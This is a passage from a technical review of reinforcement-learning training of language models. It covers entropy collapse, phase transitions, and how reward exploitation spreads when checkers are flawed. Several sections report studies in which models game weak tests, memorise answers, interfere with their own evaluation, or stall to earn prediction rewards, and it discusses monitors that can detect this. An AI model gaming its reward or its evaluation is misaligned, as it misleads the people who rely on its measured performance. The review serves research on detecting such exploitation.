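Connectives sometimes carry information, though. "Wait" may lead a model to check its work, while "thus" may lead it to a conclusion. In one reasoning model, Papamichalis and Ruane found that the connective carried 0.81 nats of information about the content token that followed. Removing connectives from the entropy calculation would therefore also discard some information about the model's strategy.

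### Other candidates for the order parameter

| Quantity | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy | Costs almost nothing | Combines errors, wording and strategy |
| Accuracy | Measures what the training is for | Misses changes of method that leave the score the same |
| Strategy-level entropy | Measures the loss of approaches directly | Requires sorting responses by strategy |
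| Fit to a potential | Is distinct from how concentrated the choices are | Requires a small set of well-defined states |
| Distance between output distributions | Requires no order parameter chosen in advance | Finds rapid changes but not their causes |

Accuracy can also make a smooth change look abrupt. If a solution needs ten correct steps and each is right 80% of the time, the whole solution is right 11% of the time. At 90% per step the figure is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. Arnold and colleagues raise this problem and also point out that a model can switch to a different method without its score changing.

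The entropy of whole responses avoids averaging over tokens. However, most possible responses to a reasoning problem are wrong, so a high value may mostly reflect variety among wrong answers, as *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) argues. Strategy-level entropy can avoid this if it counts only correct responses. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the five seven-billion-parameter models with usable results ranked in the same order by the share of strategies they kept as by coverage. For the six smaller models, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.81.

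The percentages of strategies kept are hard to interpret without knowing how many strategies the model started with. A model that still solves a problem has at least one strategy for it, so if it began with an effective number of 1.2 strategies, losing all of its variety would still leave 83%. GTPO's 83.7% could therefore mean a slight narrowing or an almost total one. Rare strategies are also easy to miss. A strategy that accounts for 1% of correct responses has a 53% chance of being absent from a sample of 64 correct responses.

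Song and Zhu use the fit to a potential as their order parameter. Their test with a lower sampling temperature showed that this fit isn't just another measure of concentration, but the curve they found is smooth, so there is no threshold for the fit to mark.

#### Comparing neighbouring output distributions

Arnold and colleagues' method avoids choosing an order parameter at all. It takes evenly spaced values of a control parameter and examines the midpoint between each neighbouring pair. The outputs from one or more settings to the left of the midpoint form a distribution P, and those from the same number of settings to the right form a distribution Q. The distance between them is

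D = ½ Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² / (P(x) + Q(x))

where the sum runs over all possible texts x. D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both. It measures how well an ideal judge could tell which side a text came from. Nobody can add up every possible text, but a sample is enough to estimate D, because a language model gives the exact probability of any text under each setting.

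A peak in D marks a place where behaviour changes quickly. With only two possible outputs, a change from 90/10 to 80/20 gives a distance of 0.02, while one from 90/10 to 10/90 gives 0.64. Other distances can be used, and for very small steps they all become proportional to the Fisher information, a standard measure of how sensitive a distribution is to a parameter.

The method is connected to the temperature view because, for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, the Fisher information with respect to 1/β equals the variance of the reward. If rewards are 0 or 1, that variance is p(1 − p), where p is the total probability of the rewarded responses, and it peaks at p = 1/2. The method would therefore find the threshold β\* even without tracking the reward.

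In the three applications described earlier (a number in the prompt, the sampling temperature and the training epoch), some of the peaks had mundane explanations. When the prompt was just a number, the Pythia models' output changed abruptly between the prompts "2020" and "2021", probably because their vocabulary represents numbers up to 2020 as one token and larger ones as two. During Pythia's pretraining, several peaks came from single checkpoints with unusual output, after which the model returned roughly to its earlier behaviour.

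Arnold and colleagues also suggest that the peak near a sampling temperature of 0.5 is better described as a crossover. A similar change appeared in a simple model that drew each word according to its overall frequency, with no interaction between words. A peak in D therefore shows where to look for a transition, but finite-size scaling is still needed to confirm one.

Long responses make the method harder to use. The experiments used outputs of only 10 tokens. If two policies diverge by 0.01 nats per token, the total over 1,000 tokens is 10 nats, and an ideal judge could nearly always tell them apart. D would then be close to 1 at every midpoint, with no visible peak. Making the steps between settings ten times smaller would reduce the total to about 0.1 nats but require ten times as many training runs. Comparing only the final answers or strategies would take less compute.

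### The case for keeping entropy

Policy entropy is easier to measure than all of these alternatives. Training software already computes token probabilities, so measuring it takes almost no extra computation, and engineers commonly log it. Strategy-level entropy requires many responses per problem and a reliable way to sort them by strategy. Verma treats policy entropy as the main gauge of a run's stability.

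The best evidence for this position comes from Jin and colleagues, who trained the same model on the same data with GRPO and varied only the weight of an entropy bonus, from −0.001 to 0.002. Runs with lower entropy gave less varied responses, and the lower a run's entropy, the worse its calibration.

Across Jin and colleagues' models, entropy had a positive rank correlation with coverage on all five mathematics benchmarks, ranging from 0.13 to 0.59. Its correlation with accuracy ranged from −0.15 to 0.42 on the same benchmarks and was −0.89 on a coding benchmark. This agrees with the GTPO results.

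These relations may not hold when the training method changes. In Wu and colleagues' run with a higher clipping limit, entropy stayed high even as the model's wording became more uniform. An entropy of 0.1 nats therefore means little by itself. But if earlier runs with the same settings stayed near 0.3, a fall to 0.1 is a good reason to sample responses and check how many different approaches remain.

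## Why reward exploitation can take over suddenly

The approach that remains after a collapse may exploit the reward. Exploitation can stay rare for much of a run and then spread to most responses. Researchers described such takeovers as phase transitions before anyone trained language models with programs that check their answers.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents with nine flawed rewards in four simulations (traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game). Each reward was a proxy for a true objective, which the researchers measured separately. They made the agents more capable, mainly by increasing the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the nine rewards, more capable agents did worse on the true objective. In four of those five cases, performance on the true objective dropped sharply at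 a certain model size, which the researchers called a phase transition.

In one simulation, an agent controlled a car joining a highway. The true objective was a short average commute, but the reward was average speed. Smaller models merged, while larger ones stopped the car on the ramp so that highway traffic didn't have to slow down. Suppose all 11 cars travel at 20 metres per second if the car merges, and the other ten travel at 24 if it stops. Stopping raises the average speed from 20 to 21.8, but the stopped car never finishes its commute.

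Model size is a better control parameter than the training step because an experimenter can hold it fixed. But a sharp drop in performance on the true objective requires only two strategies with similar rewards. Once a model is large enough to carry out the one with the slightly higher reward, training can switch to it, even if it is much worse for the true objective.

### When the checker is wrong too often

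A checking program can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. Its true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Rad and colleagues worked out how these rates affect GRPO. In the earlier example with two possible answers, where the policy gives the correct one with probability p, the mean reward becomes

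m = p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR

and the standard deviation is σ = √(m(1 − m)). A correct answer earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. Subtracting m and dividing by σ gives the average advantages:

- correct answer: J(1 − p)/σ
- wrong answer: −Jp/σ

Here J = TPR − FPR, a measure known as Youden's index. The remaining steps are the same as for a perfect checker and lead to

dp/dt = 2ηJ · [p(1 − p)]² / σ

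Every factor on the right except J is positive, so p rises towards 1 when J is positive, falls towards 0 when J is negative, and doesn't change when J is zero.

Rad and colleagues call this a phase transition, and it has some features of one. An experimenter can set J, and the accuracy a run settles at jumps from 0 to 1 as J rises past zero. Learning also slows down near that point. With p at 0.5 and equal rates of both kinds of error, learning is ten times slower at a J of 0.1 than with a perfect checker.

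However, the jump occurs only when β is exactly zero. Rad and colleagues show that any KL penalty makes the change smooth. With the penalty, the optimal policy's log-odds of a correct answer shift by J/β. If the reference policy is right half the time, accuracy climbs from 10% to 90% as J goes from −2.2β to 2.2β. At a β of 0.001, that range is only 0.0044 wide, so an experiment would probably show a jump even though the change is a smooth crossover. The crossover also occurs on a single prompt, without any interaction between prompts.

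To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with β = 0 on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly reversed some of the test results. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table gives its average accuracy after 1,410 steps.

| J | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Correct answers rejected (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
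| −0.1 | 60 | 50 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 13.4 |
| 0.3 | 70 | 0 | 14.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 70 | 16.0 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 18.6 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |

The direction of learning changes where the theory predicts, but the speed doesn't match the prediction. At the model's initial accuracy, the equation predicts that a J of −0.1 lowers accuracy about 15 times more slowly than a perfect checker raises it. In the experiment, accuracy fell by 12.6 points in the first case and rose by 8 with the perfect checker. Rad and colleagues suggest that more responses may have exceeded the length limit as the model got worse, which would have pushed J further below zero.

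### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A single J describes random errors well, but exploitation depends on errors that the policy can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty checkers and concluded that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning, while exploitable errors can make accuracy level off or collapse, sometimes even if they are rare at first.

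The clearest evidence in the survey comes from arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, who built checkers that also accepted wrong answers with a particular feature. When the feature was the word "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When a feature earned the reward only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

A high J can be misleading in such cases because J averages over all wrong answers. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of correct answers, every response that uses a certain exploit, and no other wrong answers. If the model is right half the time and uses the exploit 0.5% of the time, only 1% of its wrong answers earn a reward, so J is 0.89. But an exploiting response always earns 1, while a correct one earns 0.9 on average. The optimal policy therefore produces more exploiting responses than correct ones once β falls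 below 0.1/ln 100, or about 0.022.

#### A test with leaky test suites

Programming benchmarks contain errors of this kind by accident. A weak set of tests accepts the same wrong program every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured the effect in an experiment whose main analysis was preregistered. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 250 short Python problems for 400 steps with β = 0. The reward came from the original tests, about three per problem, in five runs and from about 105 extra tests per problem in another five.

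If the extra tests are taken as the standard, Zhang's figures imply that the original tests accepted nearly all correct programs and about 18% of wrong ones. That puts J near 0.8, which is well above zero and in the safe range. As the theory predicts, the original tests did little overall harm. Accuracy on new problems was only 0.20 percentage points lower than with the extra tests, and the upper confidence bound on this difference was 0.75 points, well within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance.

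The theory also predicts that wrong programs will die out, but they didn't. Among rewarded programs, the share that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The share stayed flat in a Llama model and declined slightly in a DeepSeek model. It didn't grow in 800-step runs with these two models either, although the Llama test had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four percentage points.

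Rewarded programs that failed the extra tests were concentrated on problems where sampling the untrained model had already revealed weak tests. They made up 45.9% of rewarded programs on those problems, compared with 2.1% elsewhere. About half were wrong, and many of the rest failed because of faults in the extra tests. The untrained models already produced most of the characteristic wrong outputs, so Zhang concludes that training selected existing mistakes and didn't teach new ones. That conclusion covers small models and short tasks.

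A wrong program that always passes the checker gets the same reward as a correct one, so the reward doesn't favor either kind, which would explain why the share stays constant.

### A surge without any change in odds

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, turn this point into a baseline for studying exploitation. Under the optimal policy with a KL penalty, an exploiting response and an honest one to the same prompt keep their original odds if both earn a reward of 1, because the reward multiplies both probabilities by the same factor:

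π\*(exploit) / π\*(honest) = π₀(exploit) / π₀(honest)

This holds at every β above zero, even though training makes both responses more common.

The exploiting share of all successes can still rise steeply when it is pooled over prompts. For example, a reference model might succeed honestly 50% of the time and by exploiting 1% of the time on an easy prompt, but 0.1% and 1% of the time on a hard one. Before training, exploits account for 2 of every 52.1 successes, or 3.8%. Once nearly every response earns the reward, exploits still make up 2% of successes on the easy prompt and 91% on the hard one. But the two prompts now produce about the same number of successes, so the pooled share is about 46%, the average of the two.

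| β | Success on easy prompt (%) | Success on hard prompt (%) | Exploiting share of successes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 88 | 7.6 | 9.0 |
| 0.3 | 97 | 24 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 99 | 62 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 99.6 | 46 |

Most of the increase comes after the model has almost mastered the easy prompt. The training curve would look like that of a model that learned to solve prompts honestly and then began to cheat, even though the ratio of exploits to honest solutions has not risen on either prompt. If hard prompts made up more than 54% of the training set, over half of all responses would eventually be exploits.

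Actual training doesn't keep the odds between exploiting and honest successes exactly fixed. As Lochab and colleagues' formula implies, the policy gradient favours whichever of two equally rewarded responses is already more common. Suppose a single unrewarded answer takes the remaining probability on each prompt and β is zero. By the time 99% of responses earn the reward, the exploiting share of successes has risen from 91% to 99.9% on the hard prompt and fallen from 2% to 0.2% on the easy one. The tipping point is where exploiting and honest successes are equally likely, so small early differences between prompts can lead to opposite outcomes.

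### How an exploit spreads between prompts

So far we have treated each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same weights for all of them. An update that reinforces an exploit on one prompt can therefore make it more likely on all the others.

Suppose the model tries a certain exploit with probability e on each of N prompts, and the checker accepts it on a fraction u of them. If V is the average reward, the exploit's advantage is 1 − V where the checker accepts it and −V where the checker rejects it. If an update on any prompt affects the exploit equally on all the others, the total push is

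N · e · [u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V] = N · e · (u − V)

The exploit therefore becomes more common while V is below u and less common once V is above u. An exploit that works on 30% of prompts can spread early in training, then decline when the model succeeds more than 30% of the time. One that works on every prompt keeps spreading until the model succeeds every time.

Li and colleagues derive a more general version, where u depends on where the model tends to produce the exploit and how strongly the prompts influence one another. They caution that other effects of sharing are about as large, so the formula can indicate a direction but not the exact threshold.

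The experiment used 64 single-digit multiplication problems and a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, small enough to compute the probability of every possible answer. In every condition, the checker accepted one wrong answer per problem, so its false-positive rate never changed. The conditions differed only in how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of rewarded answers that exploited the checker, which started at about 13%. This share was calculated within each problem and then averaged, so pooling answers across problems can't produce the changes.

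| Training method | Different wrong answer for each problem | Same wrong answer for all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients | −10.4 | +2.8 |
| Exact gradients, learning rate three times as high | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | −10.3 | +66.3 |

The +2.8 is an average over ten runs that ended between 2% and 56%, so the true effect could easily be zero. At still higher learning rates, even exploits that worked on only one problem became more common. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the effect of a shared wrong answer disappeared, which is strong evidence that shared weights cause it.

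In another version, the untrained model was about equally likely to produce the shared wrong answer on every problem. Training suppressed this exploit when the fraction of problems accepting it was one half or less, and no other fraction below 1 was tested. When all problems accepted it, training no longer suppressed it, and at the higher learning rate its share grew by 44 points. The formula explains this change because, as V approaches 1, it eventually exceeds any u below 1, so only an exploit that works on every problem can keep growing.

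A KL penalty pulls the model back towards its original odds, which can lower accuracy. When each exploit worked on only one problem, raising the penalty's weight β to 0.3 removed the beneficial suppression and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Repairing the checker helped more when the repair targeted the shared mistake. Of two repairs that removed equally many errors, the one that removed the shared mistake led to 98.7% accuracy and the other to 90.9%. At the higher learning rate, the gap was 38 percentage points.

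These results may explain why exploits did not grow in Zhang's runs, since weak tests accept different wrong programs on different problems. But such exploits shrank in the multiplication task, whereas they stayed level in Zhang's runs. Nobody has yet measured the weighted u for a language model.

### Predicting when exploitation takes over

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 GRPO runs with 33 combinations of settings, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The models solved programming problems with one of two known loopholes. It defines exploitation onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses exploit the reward.

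The initial rate of exploitation poorly predicted the time of onset. Some models that exploited more at the start reached onset later. Onset times also varied widely between runs with identical settings, so the researchers tried to predict their distribution.

Their simulator, SimHack, replaces the language model with a small table. For each training problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct response, an exploit and anything else. At every step it draws responses from these probabilities, computes their advantages as GRPO would, and updates the log-odds of each behaviour on every problem:

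change in log-odds = a · (change since the start of training) + c

The values of a and c depend on the sampled responses, and the simulator learns this dependence from real runs. The first term strengthens or weakens changes that have already happened. The second term lets an exploit on one problem raise or lower the chance of exploitation on others.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict onset in eight sets of runs of the larger model, most with different settings. The simulator's median predicted onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onset was 0.85. Using five real runs to predict five others with the same settings gave an average error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. One of the eight cases had zero error under both methods, probably because no run reached onset before training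 ended. Without that case, the average error is 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the real runs.

The settings had large effects:

- More responses per problem brought onset forward, probably because larger groups find a rare exploit sooner.
- Starting with easy problems also brought onset forward compared with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems together at the end, where few correct responses compete with exploits.
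- Four problem orders chosen with the simulator's help delayed onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary ones. Accuracy without exploitation, measured before onset, was 4.7% higher in relative terms.

The exploits that spread most weren't always the most common at first. In the loophole where a program had to pass only the examples in the problem statement, most of the early passes came from programs with ordinary mistakes. Programs with memorized answers were much rarer but eventually dominated.

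#### Exploitation that fails, then returns

The availability of rewards for honest solutions can also determine whether exploitation takes over. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two models with three to four billion parameters on programming problems in an environment where the models could interfere with their own evaluation. Both models went through the same three phases in all five runs. For about ten steps, they often tried to exploit the evaluation but usually failed. They then switched to solving problems honestly until about step 25, after which they returned to exploitation with a method that worked.

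Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to exploitation because honest solving earned too little reward. On easier problems, the stronger model kept solving honestly, but the weaker one still returned to exploitation. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update. Exploitation took over sooner as they lowered the limit from 50 to 10.

This fits the tipping point described above, because ignoring some correct responses favours exploitation. The takeover time shifted with the limit, as it would in a smooth contest. However, one model never returned to exploitation on easier problems, so a difficulty threshold could lie between the two problem sets.

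### Transition, crossover or averaging effect

Pooling probably affects when onset appears in SimHack's data, because onset depends on the problems in the current batch. Once the model in the two-prompt example is fully trained, a batch of easy prompts would contain 2% exploits and a batch of hard ones 91%. A run that moved from easy to hard prompts would show an onset in a single step, even if the policy didn't change. Some of the effect of problem order could therefore come from how onset is measured.

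Averaging can't explain why runs with identical settings have such different onsets, though. Using real runs as predictors gave a 26.9% error, which implies that single runs differed by roughly 40%. If each of the 992 problems in the main set switched independently, at a time that varied by as much as 100%, the step at which half had switched would vary by only about 4%. The problems must therefore tend to switch together, presumably because a lucky early exploit spreads to other problems through the shared weights.

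Switching together is necessary for a phase transition but not sufficient. Chance can greatly affect how long a rare answer takes to spread, even in the two-answer equation, which has no threshold. SimHack's update rule also has no built-in threshold, and it predicts onset well. Feedback between problems could still create a threshold, just as Truong and Truong's smooth rule produces a jump.

Li and colleagues' step is the best candidate for a real transition, since an experimenter can set the fraction of prompts on which an exploit works. To show that it is one, researchers would have to train until the exploiting share stops changing, then check whether the step sharpens as the number of prompts grows. They could run a first version of this test in SimHack, where each simulated run needs only an ordinary processor. Until someone runs the test, it is safer to describe the onset of exploitation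 as a crossover that pooling makes look steeper. The reversal at J = 0 is a real threshold when β is zero, but a run crosses it only if the checker accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones.

During a run, an engineer can check whether an exploit is spreading by tracking the ratio of exploits to honest successes on each prompt. If exploits make up a growing share of successes across all prompts while the ratio on each prompt stays level, the growth is only an averaging effect from the model succeeding on harder prompts. If the ratio rises on many prompts together, the exploit is spreading.

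## What a fall in entropy can reveal about reward exploitation

Engineers can track an exploit on each prompt only if they already know what it looks like. They can monitor policy entropy without that knowledge, and a fall in entropy could warn of an exploit, but entropy also falls when the policy learns the task as intended.

The advantages in the covariance formula depend only on the checker's rewards. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, rewarding the likely response lowers entropy by 0.119η whether that response solves the problem or exploits a weak test.

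A fall in entropy would be weak evidence of reward exploitation even if exploitation nearly always caused one. Suppose 5% of runs exploit the reward, and entropy halves in 95% of those runs and in 90% of the others. Seeing entropy halve would then raise the probability of exploitation from 5% to only 5.3%.

### How a spreading exploit changes strategy-level entropy

Strategy-level entropy can reveal more, because a new strategy coexists with the old ones for a while. Suppose a model solves a problem by n equally common honest approaches, and an exploit takes over a share e of its responses. If the honest approaches stay equally common,

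strategy-level entropy = −e ln e − (1 − e) ln(1 − e) + (1 − e) ln n

The entropy rises until the exploit is as common as each honest approach, at e = 1/(n + 1), and then falls towards zero. The table shows this for four honest approaches.

| Exploiting share (%) | Strategy-level entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 1.61 |
| 50 | 1.39 |
| 90 | 0.46 |
| 99 | 0.07 |

Entropy peaks when 20% of responses exploit the reward, well before exploitation onset, when half do. By onset, entropy is back at its starting value, so an alarm for low entropy would not yet have gone off. The earlier rise would be hard to see in average token entropy because it is only about 0.0002 nats per token in a 1,000-token response.

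Entropy may not visibly rise if the policy drops some honest approaches while the exploit spreads. If only two of the four honest approaches remain when the exploit reaches 20%, entropy is 1.05 nats, already below its starting value. A correct strategy that starts out rare can produce the same rise and fall, as the two-answer example showed, so the pattern is evidence that one strategy is replacing others, whether or not the new strategy is correct.

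A fall in entropy is suspicious when the measured reward keeps rising but the score on a separate test of the task levels off or falls. A monitor has to sort responses by strategy, track the share of each, and check whether the growing strategy passes the separate test. This takes a few hundred responses at a time. If 1% of responses are exploits, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

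### Rewards for the model's own certainty

Entropy collapse and reward exploitation can coincide when the reward comes from the model itself. Researchers use such rewards when they have no answer key. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) divides them into two kinds. Certainty-based rewards measure the model's confidence in its own text, and ensemble-based rewards measure agreement between responses. Majority voting, an ensemble-based reward, gives a response 1 if its final answer is the most common in the group and 0 otherwise.

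The simplest certainty-based reward is the negative of a response's average token entropy. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that maximizing this reward is the same as minimizing policy entropy. A model that repeated one word with complete certainty would earn the highest possible reward.

Another version rewards the average log-probability of a response's tokens. For a single choice, natural policy gradient then changes each logit by η times the option's log-probability, apart from a constant. Substituting this into the covariance formula gives

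ΔH ≈ −η · Var(ln π)

A variance can't be negative, so entropy falls at every step until all the remaining options are equally likely, whether or not they are correct.

A majority vote rewards whole answers rather than individual tokens. With a KL penalty of weight β, training to the optimum against a fixed vote adds 1/β to the log-odds of the winning answer, just as a checker would for a correct answer. If each new policy becomes the next reference and the same answer keeps winning, its share approaches 100%. He et al. prove this and give a rate of convergence, but the rate assumes that each round reaches its optimum, and their training makes one update per round.

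Suppose a wrong answer starts at 40% and the right one at 35%. With β = 1, five full rounds raise the wrong answer to 99% and cut the right one to 0.6%. The reward and the entropy over answers would have followed the same curves if the answer that started at 40% had been the right one.

#### Early gains and later failure

Zhang and colleagues trained three Qwen models with three certainty-based rewards and a β of 0.005. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, in some cases below its starting value. The table breaks down Qwen2.5-3B's answers to MATH500 problems.

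| Step | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

Zhang and colleagues give the last total of correct answers as 235, but their breakdown adds up to 261 right and 235 wrong, so they probably swapped the two. Either way, the early improvement came from formatting. A grader that required the right format would have recorded 28 more correct answers at step 20, when the model had two fewer. At step 40 it would have recorded almost no change since the start, although the model was solving 30 fewer problems.

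He et al. found the same rise and fall with majority voting. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using either majority voting or the true answers to compute the reward. At first, majority voting matched or beat the true answers on three benchmarks. Later its measured reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and entropy declined faster than with the true answers. They then varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of responses for five such rewards. Nearly every setting eventually failed, and the most stable run lasted about 1,000 steps.

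How a run failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the product of all the token probabilities favours short responses, because every extra token lowers the product, so the model's answers became too brief. Rewards based on averages over tokens led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting degraded more gradually. An alarm on response length would therefore have to trigger on both unusually short and unusually long responses.

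He and colleagues also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using a certainty-based reward. In 22 cases, training raised the probability of the answer that was already most likely, whether it was right or wrong. The most likely answer changed between right and wrong in only three cases.

#### Starting entropy as a predictor

Researchers disagree about whether starting entropy predicts the outcome. Zhang and colleagues blended the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. Models that started with at least 0.489 nats of entropy improved under a certainty-based reward, while those that started with 0.436 or less barely improved. But when He and colleagues compared two model families, the base models started with higher entropy than their fine-tuned counterparts and failed sooner.

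The two findings may be compatible. A model with high entropy has more room for quick gains such as better formatting, but how long the gains last depends on whether the answers it favours are right. He et al. conclude that entropy is a consequence of the model narrowing its range of answers, and that entropy alone can't predict when this narrowing will help.

### Agents that retreat to predictable places

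*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, from July 2026, describes an exploit that also simplifies the model's behaviour. The study trained Qwen3 agents on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, with a limit of 50 actions per attempt. At each step the agent predicted features of what it would observe next, and a program checked the prediction. Completing the task earned 10. The agent also earned a small reward whenever its prediction score improved on the previous step:

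prediction reward = λ · (score now − score at the previous step)

With λ at 0.1, these rewards add up to at most 0.1 over an attempt, because the intermediate scores cancel. That looks harmless next to a task reward of 10. But if every attempt in a group fails, the prediction rewards supply most of the differences between attempts. GRPO then divides by their standard deviation. Ignoring a small penalty for invalid actions, an attempt with a total change in score of s has an advantage of

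λ(s − mean of s) / (λ · standard deviation of s) = (s − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s)

The weight λ cancels, so making the prediction reward smaller doesn't weaken its effect. As predicted, runs with a λ of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 had similarly large advantages, and all three collapsed.

The agents learned to make their surroundings predictable by staying put. In a replay, a collapsed agent visited 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time. Its predictions were perfect and it almost never took an invalid action, but it completed no tasks.

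| Parameters | Success starts to decline steadily (step) | Success first reaches zero (step) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 15–20 | 30 |
| 4 billion | about 45 | 85 |
| 8 billion | about 48 | 65 |

The prediction made before the runs, that smaller models would collapse earlier and the largest last, was wrong. With so few runs, any ranking is uncertain. A second run of the four-billion-parameter model reached zero at step 55, so changing only the random seed moved the collapse by 30 steps, more than the gap between the two larger models.

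#### Attempts to reverse the collapse

None of the attempts to rescue a collapsed agent worked. The smallest model stayed at zero for another 120 steps under the same settings. The run mentioned earlier, in which λ gradually faded, did not recover despite about 30 steps with almost no prediction reward. In a third attempt, training resumed from a collapsed checkpoint without the division by the standard deviation, and the agent failed every trial in 11 evaluations over the next 50 steps.

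Each evaluation had 32 attempts, so the agent's true success rate was probably below 0.9%. As in the Countdown runs, the agent may have failed to recover because it had too few successes. Leaving out the division from the start prevented the collapse, and the success rate was 51.6%, compared with 49.5% for agents with no prediction reward.

Entropy rose again after the collapse, to between 0.39 and 0.52 nats. This was higher than in some of the study's healthy runs, so an engineer who looked at entropy only at that point would have seen nothing wrong.

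#### A warning rule with three conditions

The study proposed an alarm that goes off once a run has met all three of these conditions:

- entropy has declined;
- prediction accuracy is at least 95%;
- the average attempt uses at least 95% of the allowed steps.

The alarm's thresholds came from four collapsed runs. In three other runs that collapsed, the alarm went off 73, 53 and 13 steps before success fell to 6.5% or less and stayed there. This counts against the claim that collapse gives no warning, at least for this kind of failure. The alarm also went off in one of 11 healthy runs, which later scored somewhat below the average of comparable runs.

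With samples this small, three detections out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29%, and one false alarm in 11 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 41%. Two of the healthy runs had influenced the design of the rule, so they were not an independent test. The study never scored the rule on five more collapses that came after the evaluation date.

The rule also misses another kind of failure. When the study used prediction as a supervised side task instead of a reward, two of the three eight-billion-parameter runs collapsed. The study measured attempt length in only one of those two, and attempts did not lengthen to the limit. The third run scored zero in three early evaluations, then recovered by itself and reached 72% success.

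Entropy probably contributes least to the alarm, since it falls in most runs. The other two conditions describe this exploit. An agent that completes a task finishes early, so long attempts are a rough measure of failure. To build a similar rule for a coding model, a team would have to know what that model's exploit looks like.

### Why one entropy threshold won't work

A fixed entropy threshold would be an unreliable alarm for collapse. In the agent study, an alarm set at 0.1 nats would have gone off in three runs that were not collapsing. One reached 0.095 nats while its success rate was improving, another reached 0.094 while its predictions were getting worse, and the third fell to 0.04 just before its success rate jumped from 28% to 59%. Starting entropy also varies, from about 0.25 to 0.72 nats in the reasoning runs discussed earlier, so the same threshold would be stricter for some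 models than for others.

When entropy collapses and then explodes, Verma recommends looking at entropy, reward spread and response length together. If the reward rises while evaluation scores fall, the first step is to examine each component of the reward and audit the model's behaviour. In one of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

This advice comes from one practitioner's projects, so any numerical threshold taken from those runs would need retesting on a different model or task. Small evaluations can also mislead. Verma describes one whose ranking changed when it grew from 36 samples to 500. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 8.3 percentage points with 36 samples and 2.2 with 500.

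### Other signals of exploitation

| Signal | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy | Unusually fast narrowing | Whether the favoured responses are honest |
| Strategy-level entropy | One approach replacing others | Whether the new approach is honest |
| Reward spread within a group | Prompts that no longer provide a learning signal | Whether the responses all succeeded, failed or exploited the reward |
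| KL divergence from the reference | A large shift towards behaviour that used to be rare | Exploits that were already common |
| Final-layer energy loss | Responses that suit a reward model but not the prompt | Exploits that are relevant to the prompt |
| Similar entropy patterns in two attempts | Problems that were probably in the training data | Whether the model earned its reward honestly |
| Independent test of the task | A gap between the reward and the task | Exploits that also fool the test |

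Reward spread is ambiguous because a low success rate and a high one can produce the same value. If rewards are 0 or 1, the standard deviation is 0.3 whether 10% or 90% of responses earn the reward. Logging each part of the reward separately is more informative. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, the share of groups in which every attempt failed rose to 100% in the two collapsing runs that recorded it, but fell to about 25% in healthy runs. If the task reward no longer varies within groups but the prediction reward does, the prediction reward is driving the updates.

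KL divergence depends on how rare a behaviour used to be. If a response goes from a probability of 0.1% to near certainty, the divergence is about 6.9 nats, but if it started at 20%, the divergence is only 1.6 nats. A legitimate solution produces the same jump as an equally rare exploit, so a sudden rise in KL is a reason to read the responses, but it doesn't show whether they exploit the reward.

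A slow rise in KL divergence may indicate how widely training has changed a model. He and colleagues found that training with majority voting stayed stable for 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems but led to exploitation on 512 or more. The divergence reached 0.057 nats with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. They suggest that small datasets change the model's behaviour only locally, but this is a correlation across dataset sizes, not a test of KL divergence as a warning sign of exploitation.

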